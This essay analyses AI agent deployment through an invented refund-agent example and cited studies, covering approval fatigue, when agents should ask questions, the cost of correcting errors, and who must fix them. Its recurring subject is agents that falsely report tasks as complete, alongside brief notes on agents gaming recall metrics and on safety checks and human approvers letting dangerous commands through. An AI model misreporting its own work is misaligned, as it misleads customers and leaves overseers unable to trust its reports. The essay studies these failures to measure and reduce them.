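People who receive many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

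Most approval requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720, and the agent found a safer alternative for four of the other seven, which left three for the user.

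Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people were reading the permission requests. Partway through each coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

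The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than developers whose own data was at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, agrees that the automatic check is better than constant requests but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

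Fatigue may also explain part of the rise in automatic approval, which Anthropic reads as growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports about agents and files, including 80 in which users had let the agent take any action without asking them. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session.

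Requests can also be hard to judge. In 31 of those reports, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a set-up script allows whatever code is inside the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user could undo the action. For the refund agent, a useful request would include the amount, the account and the deadline for recalling the payment.

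### A test of necessity

To test whether a question was necessary, the software can make the agent record, just before asking, what it would do if nobody answered. The record should be specific, such as "refund £180 to the original card". After the user answers, a program compares this default with what the agent does. If they are the same, the interruption was unnecessary. Users shouldn't see the default, because some would simply agree with it.

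An agent may predict its own behaviour wrongly. To check, the company can restart a copy of the agent from the same point, with questions switched off and a simulated payment system, and see what it does. A few runs are better than one because the agent's behaviour may vary.

A user's answer can also change the agent's action for the worse. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of simulated user, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. With the original request, the agent succeeded without asking. So the company should also record whether each change of action improved the outcome.

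Many questions interrupt the user unnecessarily. Of the 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Zhang and colleagues rate a question as valuable only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it.

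An agent can run a version of the necessity test before it asks a question. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for programming. For each possible question, its software generates two plausible answers and writes three programs for each answer. It runs all six programs on the same inputs and counts an output only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree. If the two answers never lead to different outputs, the software drops the question.

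Fang and colleagues tried the method with four models on 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones. On average, 45% of the questions asked matched one on the benchmark's list of necessary questions, and the method found 38% of that list. When models decided for themselves whether to ask, 42% of their questions matched and they found 19% of the list. The comparison of programs discards some useful questions. For GPT-5-mini, leaving it out raised the share of necessary questions found from 35% to 39%, but lowered the share of questions asked that were necessary from 36% to 28%.

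A refund agent could do this with less work by determining which tool call would follow from each answer. If the fare rules allow only one type of refund, "card" and "voucher" would lead to the same result, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

### When a question is worth asking

A question can be worth asking even if the answer will probably change nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's default is wrong and that the answer would correct it, *C* the cost of that error and *q* the cost of the question. On average, asking saves *p* × *C* and costs *q*, so the agent should ask when

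*p* × *C* > *q*, or equivalently *p* > *q* / *C*

Suppose a question takes 2 minutes. If the error would cost 45 minutes, the agent should ask when *p* is above 2/45, or 4.4%. If it would cost 14 minutes, the threshold is 2/14, or 14.3%. (The next section explains where the 45 and 14 minutes come from.)

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general form of the rule. For each possible question, the agent estimates the value of its best action after each possible answer, then averages these values, weighting each by the answer's probability. It subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

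The necessity test estimates *p* for each kind of question, provided the changes corrected errors. Suppose the refund agent asks 1,700 questions of three kinds in a month.

| Question | Times asked | Answer corrected the default | Share | Cost of the error | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Which of your two bookings should I cancel? | 400 | 160 | 40% | 45 min | 4.4% |
| Should I cancel it for everyone in your group? | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 45 min | 4.4% |
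| Should I refund the card you paid with? | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 14 min | 14.3% |

The question about the group is worth keeping, even though it made no difference in 280 of 300 cases, because it took 600 minutes and prevented errors that would have taken 900 minutes to correct. The question about the card took 2,000 minutes and saved 280, so the agent should stop asking it. The company should therefore judge each kind of question by its total effect, because judging each case in hindsight would make most of the group questions look like mistakes.

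The estimate for the group question is fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 10%. Misunderstandings could also reverse the result. If the answers corrected 20 defaults but made 8 correct ones wrong, the net gain would be 12 in 300, or 4%, just below the threshold.

The 2 minutes are mostly the customer's, so a company that counted only its own staff's time would miss most of the time that questions take. The total burden of a question may also be greater than the time it takes to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the burdens of notifying a person, getting the answer and delaying the task. In its model, an agent with other work to do may do better by asking early, because the person can answer while the agent continues. The agent can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one. When several agents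 share one person, the best question to answer first depends on everything else in the queue, so no score that each agent calculates by itself gives the best order.

A company that can't yet estimate *p* could limit the number of questions instead. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight models and simulated customers who gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. The study measured the burden on users by combining the number of questions with how readable and useful they were. A limit of three cut this burden by 36%, and a limit of one cut it by 73%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of their original task scores, but that makes the limits look better than they were, because the agents could earn much of the score without asking anything. A limit of three preserved 80% of the improvement that came from asking, and a limit of one preserved 49%.

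The right limit on questions depends on how well the agent asks them. On telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. In *LHAW* (2026), however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from each question when its instructions described the user as a busy executive.

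### Approvals that guard against rare, grave errors

An approval request counts as necessary only if the person refused or changed the proposed action, because the agent would have taken that action by default. By that standard, 97% of the requests in Claude Code were unnecessary. But some approvals exist to prevent errors so rare that a month's records may not contain any.

Suppose that 1 in 2,000 requests to send a refund to a new bank account is fraudulent, and that each fraud causes a loss equivalent to 10,000 minutes of someone's time. A check that caught every fraud would save an average of 5 minutes per request, so it would be worth doing even if it took someone 2 minutes. With 1,000 such requests a month, there is a 61% chance that none is fraudulent, in which case the necessity test would show 1,000 approvals and no changes.

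Those records would not justify dropping the check. After 1,000 requests without a fraud, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The check is worthwhile at any rate above 2/10,000, or 0.02%, and the company would need about 15,000 requests without a fraud to be reasonably sure that the rate was below that.

However, this calculation assumes that staff notice every fraud. If they notice a share *s*, the check saves 5 × *s* minutes per request, so a 2-minute check is worthwhile only if *s* is above 40%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment noticed 13.6%. If staff click "approve" after five seconds, the check takes little of their time, but the company may be relying on a safeguard that hardly works.

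To measure *s*, the company can copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a fraudulent test request that pays nothing if someone approves it. Trębacz and colleagues similarly tested their automatic reviewer on invented dangerous actions because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contained too few real ones.

### Questions the agent should have asked

An agent that never asks questions asks no unnecessary ones, so researchers measure missed questions by removing information from a task and checking whether the agent asks for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or guessing. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a gap. The results below are for the database tasks,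 with three attempts at each.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 14.0% | 55.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 22.7% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 59.2% | 35.6% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61.2% | 54.3% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

Precision alone would make GPT-5.3-Codex look like the best of the four, but it missed 86% of the gaps. Success rates fell more than a deployer should expect, because Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent had to fill every gap to pass. Newer models may also do better.

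Recall shouldn't be the only target, since an agent can raise it by asking about everything, and may learn to do so to avoid being marked wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) guards against this by pairing each case where the agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act. A refund company could write two versions of a cancellation request, one from a customer with a single booking and one from a customer with two. A good agent would ask which booking to cancel only in the second.

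Agents can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in a task and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, agents that learned it 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, close to the 80% with full instructions. Success fell to 50% if they learned it 30% of the way through, and to 40% if they never did. Learning a missing input, such as which data source to use, made less difference. Agents succeeded 46% of the time if they learned the input early, 36% if they learned it halfway through and 33% if they never did. Some of these groups were small, so the apparent benefit of learning the input halfway through could be due to chance.

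In 300 other sessions where agents could ask questions freely, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was late to ask about an unclear goal. Asking everything at the start would not work either. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task but not explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%, because many gaps became apparent only during the work. For refunds, the agent should settle what the customer wants at the start and ask about anything else before it calls the refund tool.

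In ordinary use, nobody has a list of the gaps, so the company has to look for missed questions in failed tasks. Suppose reviewers randomly select 200 of the 1,800 failed tasks. For each, they read the record up to the agent's decisive action and write down any question the customer could have answered but the agent could not have looked up. They then see how the task ended and judge whether the answer would have prevented the failure. If they see the ending first, almost any failure can look preventable. They should also review some successful tasks in the same way, without knowing which are which.

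If a question would have prevented 50 of the 200 sampled failures, the estimate for all 1,800 is 450, with a 95% range of roughly 350 to 560. The agent's questions corrected 200 defaults, so it caught 200 of the 650 errors that a question could have prevented, a recall of 31%. Its precision was 200 out of 1,700 questions, or 12%. The company could improve both by dropping the question about the card and looking for what the 450 missed cases have in common. If each missed error takes 45 minutes to correct, preventing them all would justify up to about 10,000 extra two-minute questions a month, or one for every task.

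## Calculating what errors cost to correct

The value of a two-minute question depends on how long the error it prevents would take to correct. The previous section used invented figures of 14 minutes for some errors and 45 for others. A company can calculate its own by adding up the time people spend noticing an error, diagnosing it, repairing its effects and redoing the task, plus the damage done in the meantime.

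### Who pays for an error

The customer whose £180 refund never arrived checks her bank statement, searches for the agent's message and contacts the company. A member of staff finds the original task and works out that the refund is still waiting for approval. He withdraws the stuck request so that nobody pays it twice, then issues the refund himself. By then the customer may have paid an overdraft charge.

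Most of this work would have been unnecessary if the agent had reported that it couldn't complete the refund, because someone would have read its note and issued the refund.

| Part of the cost | Failure without a false claim | False completion claim | Who usually bears it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Noticing | 0 min | 10 min | Customer |
| Diagnosing | 2 min | 12 min | Deployer's staff |
| Repairing | 0 min | 6 min | Deployer's staff |
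| Redoing the task | 12 min | 12 min | Deployer's staff |
| Damage meanwhile | 0 min | 5 min | Customer or a third party |
| **Total** | **14 min** | **45 min** | |

The middle column applies to 1,200 tasks a month, made up of 900 failures the agent reported and 300 failures without a clear claim. Each of the 300 probably takes longer to deal with, because some of those customers also have to find out that nothing happened, so a real company should time them separately. Errors can lose people money as well as time. If an hour of staff time costs £30, an overdraft charge of £2.50 is equivalent to 5 minutes.

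Staff spend 30 of the 45 minutes, and the customer or a third party, such as a hotel that keeps a room for a guest who isn't coming, spends the other 15. Those 15 minutes won't appear in the company's payroll. The agent developer's engineers also spend time investigating, but one investigation may cover hundreds of errors, so it's simpler to count that time as part of the cost of the fix.

Open-source contributors who use agents to write pull requests (proposed code changes) also save themselves time while adding work for the maintainers who review them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents also complained about low-effort submissions from newcomers. The survey recorded people's impressions of their workload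 and didn't time any reviews.

### Measuring the minutes

Timestamps are the easiest data to collect, but they measure elapsed time. A complaint that arrives on day 11 and closes on day 12 is open for a day, though staff may spend only half an hour on it. The company should record when someone opens and closes the case on screen, and leave out the hours it spent in a queue.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a software company's ordinary records to measure how long pull requests spent in review, how often developers reverted them, and whether bug fixes followed within 7 or 14 days. Bots had written about 38% of the review entries, so the researchers measured review time from the first review or comment by a person. The refund company should likewise ignore the automatic message that acknowledges a complaint.

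Conversation logs give a closer estimate of the time a user was active. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts each window in which the user typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the user worked with several agents. Ten-minute windows are too coarse to measure time spent on a refund, but a company could use one-minute windows. The method would still miss the time when a customer spends five minutes reading her bank statement without typing.

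An agent's running time can be very different from the time its user spends. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the median time per 100 committed lines was 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 5.5 minutes when the developer and the agent both contributed. The researchers warn that neither session time nor the agent's running time accounts for the user's own time. A developer may have spent most of the 10.7 minutes doing something else.

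When a customer corrects the agent within the conversation, the company can multiply the number of extra turns after the error by the average time per turn. If the correction happens later, the company can use the shared task identifier to find the reopened case and add the minutes spent on it.

Someone has to time a sample of cases to get the average time per turn and to divide staff time into diagnosing, repairing and redoing. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled 143 hours of developers' screen recordings by activity, to the nearest ten seconds or so. They then excluded recordings that were badly broken, showed cheating, or differed in length from the developer's own report by more than 20%, which left 84 hours. A customer-service company could record 50 corrections, with the staff's consent,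 and label them the same way.

Asking people how long they spent is easier than timing them, but a company should compare their estimates with its timed sample. The developers in that study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### Median, mean and worst cases

Correction times are usually very uneven. Suppose the 600 false claims in the example break down as follows.

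| Cases | Time to correct each | Total time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 480 | 20 min | 9,600 min |
| 108 | 90 min | 9,720 min |
| 12 | 640 min | 7,680 min |
| **600** | **45 min on average** | **27,000 min** |

The median of 20 minutes fairly describes a typical correction. Calculating the total time requires the mean, because multiplying the median by 600 corrections gives 12,000 minutes, less than half of the true total.

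The mean depends heavily on the 12 worst cases, which take up 28% of the time. A random sample of 50 false claims has a 35% chance of missing all 12, and the other 588 average only 33 minutes. The company can avoid missing them by timing every case that stays open unusually long and sampling the rest. It should also read the 12 cases individually, because they may have a common cause, such as group bookings paid for with several cards.

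Some harm doesn't belong in an average. Suppose the agent falsely tells a customer that it has moved her flight to Thursday, and she misses her father's funeral. If the company recorded the 600 minutes that she and the staff spent on the complaint, the mean time per false claim would rise from 45 to 46 minutes. That mean would be correct, but nobody could tell from it that the most serious harm of the month had occurred.

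The company should keep a list of irreversible harms, such as leaked passport details, permanently deleted records and payments that the bank can't recall. It should report this list next to the average, however much time the agent saves. For each harm, it should record what happened, whom it affected, how long it went unnoticed and whether the agent could do it again.

Such a list will usually be short. In coding, 90.50% of the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues studied led to extra effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage to a system. A person should decide what goes on the list, because the language model that labelled the severity of those breakdowns matched the experts' labels in only 64% of cases, its worst result on any of the six questions it answered. The two experts agreed in 71% of cases.

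### The net saving per task

With these costs, the company can calculate how much time the agent saves:

net saving per task = time without the agent − review − interruptions − sum over error types of (frequency × correction cost)

In the example, a task takes staff 12 minutes without the agent.

| | Calculation | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---:|
| Time without the agent | | 12.00 |
| Review | | −0.50 |
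| Interruptions | 0.3 × 2 | −0.60 |
| Failures without a false claim | 12% × 14 | −1.68 |
| False completion claims | 6% × 45 | −2.70 |
| **Net saving** | | **6.52** |

The half-minute of review per task adds up to 5,000 minutes a month, roughly enough for four minutes of checking on each of 1,260 claims. The 0.3 interruptions per task come to 3,000 a month, made up of the 1,700 questions and 1,000 approval requests from the previous section and 300 identity checks that company policy requires.

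The formula counts 12 minutes as saved even when the agent fails. This is correct as long as the correction cost includes the 12 minutes that staff spend redoing the task. A failure that the agent reports then leaves the company two minutes worse off than if it had not used the agent for that task, not counting time spent on review and interruptions.

At 10,000 tasks a month, the saving is about 1,087 hours. Correcting errors takes an average of 5.48 minutes per task. False completion claims account for 2.70 of those minutes, or about half, although they make up only a third of the failures.

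If everything else stayed the same, the saving would vanish when false claims reached

(12 − 0.5 − 0.6 − 1.68) / 45 = 9.22 / 45 ≈ 20.5% of tasks.

The agent would then be achieving the customer's goal in only 67.5% of tasks. The saving would also disappear if the rate stayed at 6% but the average false claim took about 154 minutes to correct. The average is now 45 minutes, and a few more cases like the 12 worst would bring it noticeably closer to 154.

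The net saving of 6.52 minutes per task is the 7.82 minutes that staff save minus the 1.30 minutes that customers and third parties lose. Of that loss, 0.90 minutes come from false claims and 0.40 from answering questions and completing identity checks. A company could increase its own saving by making customers do more of the checking. To judge whether customers benefit overall, it would also have to measure how long they used to spend on hold and on the phone with staff.

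The formula also leaves out the price of the agent. At £30 an hour, 7.82 minutes of staff time are worth £3.91, so the company loses money if the agent costs more than that per task.

### What an honest failure is worth

An agent that reports a failure honestly instead of falsely claiming success saves 31 minutes (45 minus 14), even though it still hasn't got the customer a refund. Two agents with the same 82% goal achievement rate can therefore save very different amounts of time. The agent in the example would save 8.38 minutes per task if it reported all its failures honestly, but only 2.80 if it claimed success every time it failed.

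This affects which fault a company should fix first. Getting the agent to report failure in all 600 cases where it falsely claimed success would save 18,600 minutes a month. Getting it to succeed at all 1,200 of the other failed tasks would save 16,800 minutes and would probably be much harder.

Suppose the company adds a check that queries the payment system before the agent sends its last message. If there is no completed refund, the check replaces the claim with a statement that the refund needs approval and passes the task to staff. The check catches 480 of the 600 false claims. It also wrongly stops 160 of the 8,000 true ones, because the payment system is sometimes slow to update. Staff need 3 minutes to clear each of those 160.

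| | Calculation | Minutes a month |
|---|---|---:|
| False claims made honest | 480 × 31 | 14,880 |
| False alarms | 160 × 3 | −480 |
| **Value of the check** | | **14,400** |

The check saves 240 hours a month, increasing the net saving from 6.52 to 7.96 minutes per task. About 4,960 false alarms a month would cancel out this benefit. The goal achievement rate would remain 82%, so a company that tracked only that rate would see no reason to keep the check.

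The company saves the full 31 minutes only if it corrects the false claim before the customer relies on it. An audit at the end of the month may find the same false claims, but by then many customers will have looked for their money, complained and waited for an answer.

### How long the work would have taken otherwise

The 12-minute baseline is hard to establish. If the agent handles the simple refunds and staff handle the complicated ones, the staff's current average will be too high. One remedy is to assign staff a small random share of all tasks and record how long each takes.

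Some tasks arise only because the agent is available, so the agent saves no time by doing them. For example, people who would never have telephoned to ask about a refund may ask in a chat window. They may still be glad of the answer. If 20% of the agent's tasks were of this kind, the average time without the agent would fall from 12 minutes to 9.6, and the net saving would fall from 6.52 minutes to 4.12.

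Estimates of the time agents save can also be too high in programming. METR used its transcript method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff and estimated that their work with the agent would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it, figures it calls a soft upper bound. A colleague who reviewed eight pull requests judged that the equivalent of three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. The judge model that estimated the time without AI also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, which is the same mistake as counting a silent customer as a resolved case.

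METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, with separate questions about how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for value were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for work that wasn't worth doing by hand. The sample was not random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

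### Evidence from code review

The study by He and colleagues shows how a saving for one group can create a cost for another. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

The company reached the goal. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews took over much of the work, growing from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

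He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay seems to come more from a shortage of reviewers' attention than from extra repair work. The 20% refers to elapsed time, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend that much longer reading.

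A company that counted only reviewers' hours could easily misread such a case. Review would look cheap partly because people had stopped doing it, and the cost of any defects they missed would be recorded later under another heading. So far there is little sign of missed defects. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and after AI-written changes merged, the developers who submitted them were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss production incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also expect smaller productivity gains at most other companies, since this one adopted AI early and did not limit spending. Among developers who submitted pull requests, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per person per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

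### Trials that timed developers

He et al. had to estimate what would have happened without AI. Becker et al., at METR, measured it in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

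The labelled recordings partly explain the slowdown. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written, and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so some of the time they spent prompting and waiting also produced nothing they kept. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the measured slowdown applies to older models. But the developers misjudged the AI's effect on their speed by almost 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to time people instead of asking them.

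A follow-up trial that began in August 2025 found some evidence that AI saved time. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had been in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial left out work that AI would have helped with most. Others ran an agent in the background while they worked on something else and couldn't say how long each task had taken. A customer-service company should have less trouble running such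 a trial, because it can assign incoming tasks at random without asking staff which ones to include.

### Surveys of repair time

Several companies have surveyed office workers about the time they spend repairing poor AI output, often called "workslop". The three companies cited below all sell something they present as a remedy.

Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software with AI agents, hired Hanover Research to survey 3,200 AI users at large companies in November 2025. It reports that employees lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves (37% in the full report, according to HR Dive) to correcting, rewriting and checking. The 46% in the invented example (5.48 minutes out of 12) is close to this figure only by coincidence, and Workday's figure covers every kind of AI use.

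*Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop* (Boulette, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 business users by the automation company Zapier. Respondents reported spending an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, and 11% reported ten hours or more. In sales and customer support, the average was three hours. Employees with training spent about five hours a week on repairs and those without training about two, yet 94% of the trained group and 69% of the untrained group thought AI made them more productive. Boulette attributes this to trained employees using AI more and for harder work. Hours of repair are hard to interpret without also measuring how much work AI did.

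BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed 1,150 American desk workers with Stanford's Social Media Lab in September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% had received low-quality AI-generated work from others in the past month. Its *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the average time spent on each incident at 1 hour 56 minutes and the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000, BetterUp multiplies this monthly cost by 12 months and 4,000 affected employees to get about $9 million a year.

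In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, however, a BetterUp researcher says that people spent only about 20 minutes more on each incident than they would have if the sender hadn't used AI. Colleagues also sent poor work before AI. If the $186 covers the full 1 hour 56 minutes, the part due to AI is about $32, and the company's annual cost falls from $9 million to roughly $1.5 million.

Neither these surveys nor the developer studies measure how long it takes to correct one false completion claim by an agent, how much time customers or third parties spend dealing with an error, or how much the damage costs before anybody notices it. The surveys also can't include time lost to errors that people haven't recognised. They give a deployer reason to expect substantial repair costs, but the deployer has to get the 14 and the 45 minutes from its own cases.

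### Whether correction time is wasted

Some of the time people spend correcting an agent may be useful to them. They learn what the agent does badly and how to word a request, and seeing a wrong result can help them decide what they want. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, developers often worked out their requirements as they went along.

Correction time should include only the extra time that the agent's error caused. If a customer has already asked for a voucher and has to repeat the request, the extra minute counts. If she decides she would prefer a voucher only after seeing the options, it doesn't count, because she would have needed that minute with a member of staff too.

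The evidence on whether developers get better at using AI with practice is mixed. He et al. found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of use and twice that earlier level after nine. This may be partly because they learned from mistakes, but the models also improved during those months, and productive developers may simply have used AI more. Becker et al. saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with the Cursor code editor. Neither study compared people who corrected many errors with people who corrected few, so neither can separate the effect of correcting errors from that of ordinary practice.

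Even if people learn from an error, the company shouldn't subtract the value of the lesson from the error's cost. Suppose a 12-minute diagnosis reveals that the refund tool's "awaiting approval" message is ambiguous, and a clearer message leads the agent to report 50 failures the next month that it would otherwise have falsely claimed as completed. Next month's calculation will already include the 1,550 minutes saved, because there will be fewer false claims. Subtracting the saving from the cost of the original error as well would count the same benefit twice.

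The people who spend time discovering an agent's error also may not benefit from what they learn. A developer who works with an agent every day can use the lesson the same afternoon, but a customer who cancels one booking a year spends 10 minutes finding out that the agent's confirmation was false and mainly learns to phone next time instead of using the agent.

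## Assigning responsibility for acting on the findings

A customer who phones next time protects herself, but the agent will keep sending the same false confirmation to other people. To stop it, the person responsible for acting on the error must also have the power to change the agent, but often someone else has that power.

### Duty without power

Suppose the monthly audit estimates that the refund agent made about 600 false completion claims. The customer-service manager has to deal with the complaints, but she can't edit the agent's instructions. An engineer at the agent developer could edit them in ten minutes, but his manager judges him on new features and nobody has asked him to read the audit. Both would agree that the agent needs fixing, but neither is responsible for fixing it, so the next monthly audit finds about 600 more false claims.

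Payment terms can also discourage the developer from making repairs. The check described in the previous section, which queries the payment system before the agent's last message, would save the deployer's staff 120 hours a month and its customers another 120. The developer would have to build the check but would save nothing. If the deployer pays $0.99 per resolution and counts a customer's silence as a resolution, the developer could lose up to $475 a month, because the check would hand 480 more tasks to staff. The deployer should therefore pay for such repairs or write them into the contract.

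*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 for federal staff and outside experts. Participants, who included model developers, deployers and independent evaluators, asked "Who's responsible for remediating incidents?" and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They also said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. These remarks come from meeting notes, so they don't show how many organisations have nobody responsible for acting on findings.

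### Owners, deadlines and authority

The refund company could assign its findings as follows. The deadlines are invented and come from no law.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | What the owner may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong outcome** | Deployer's refunds manager | Put the customer's case right in 2 working days | Pay refunds by hand; have the developer restore the agent's earlier version |
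| **False completion claim** | Deployer's customer-service manager | Tell the customer in 1 working day | Write to everyone affected; replace the agent's confirmations with a neutral message |
| **Excess questions** | Developer's product manager | 30 days | Remove or reword a question |
| **Breach of permission** | Deployer's security lead on duty | 1 hour | Switch off one tool or all of the agent's access |
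| **Harm to an outsider** | A named director of the deployer | Stop the harm in 1 hour; tell the outsider in 24 hours | Stop the agent; notify the outsider before the investigation ends |

Each owner needs a deputy because agents also run when the owner is off work. If a different company controls the means of repair, the contract has to establish in advance that the owner can order a repair. For instance, a refunds manager doesn't really have that authority if they must negotiate with the developer before it restores an earlier version of the agent.

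Switching off a tool by mistake would create little extra work, though companies may hesitate to let one person on the night shift do it. The agent receives about 14 tasks an hour, so if the security lead stopped it for an hour without good reason, staff would have to do about 14 tasks themselves, which would take less than three hours in total. A real breach that continued until the morning meeting could do far more harm.

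The owner remains responsible for a finding even after somebody else agrees to make the repair. The finding stays open under the owner's name until a new measurement confirms that the repair worked.

### Routing a finding by its cause

Who makes the repair depends on what went wrong. An investigator can work down this list, which starts with the causes that are easiest to check.

| Cause | Sign in the record | Who makes the repair |
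|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | The agent was able to do something that the policy forbids | Deployer's security team |
| **Tool** | The tool returned a wrong or ambiguous result | The team that runs the tool |
| **Instructions** | The agent followed a bad instruction, or two instructions conflicted | Agent developer |
| **Unclear request** | The customer's words fit two different goals | Agent developer, who can add a question |
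| **Model** | Everything above was in order and the agent still acted wrongly | Agent developer, who also informs the model provider |

The model comes last because the developer can attribute a failure to it only after ruling out the other causes. To test a suspected cause, the developer can rerun the task several times in simulation, as in the test for unnecessary questions, and change one thing, such as the wording of the tool's "awaiting approval" message. If the false claim disappears in most of these runs, the message is at least part of the cause.

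An error can have several causes. An agent that refunds £1,800 instead of £180 may have misread the amount, but it also had permission to pay £1,800. The company should usually restrict the permission first, because a lower limit also guards against mistakes nobody has thought of.

Many findings won't fit any row. In their 20,574 coding sessions, Tang and colleagues attributed 36.49% of the episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, 15.36% to an unclear instruction and 11.11% to the agent acting before it had gathered enough information. In another 26.85%, they could identify the failure from the conversation but not its cause. They couldn't determine the cause in 48.17% of the episodes of misreported work. If the refund agent's false claims were as hard to explain, about 290 of the 600 would have no known cause.

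Even the labelled causes are uncertain. Two experts who labelled the same episodes agreed on the cause in only 65% of them. "Failure to follow an instruction" is also a leftover category. It describes what the agent did but doesn't establish whether the model or the product around it was at fault. Teams that receive a finding based on such labels will sometimes be right to send it back.
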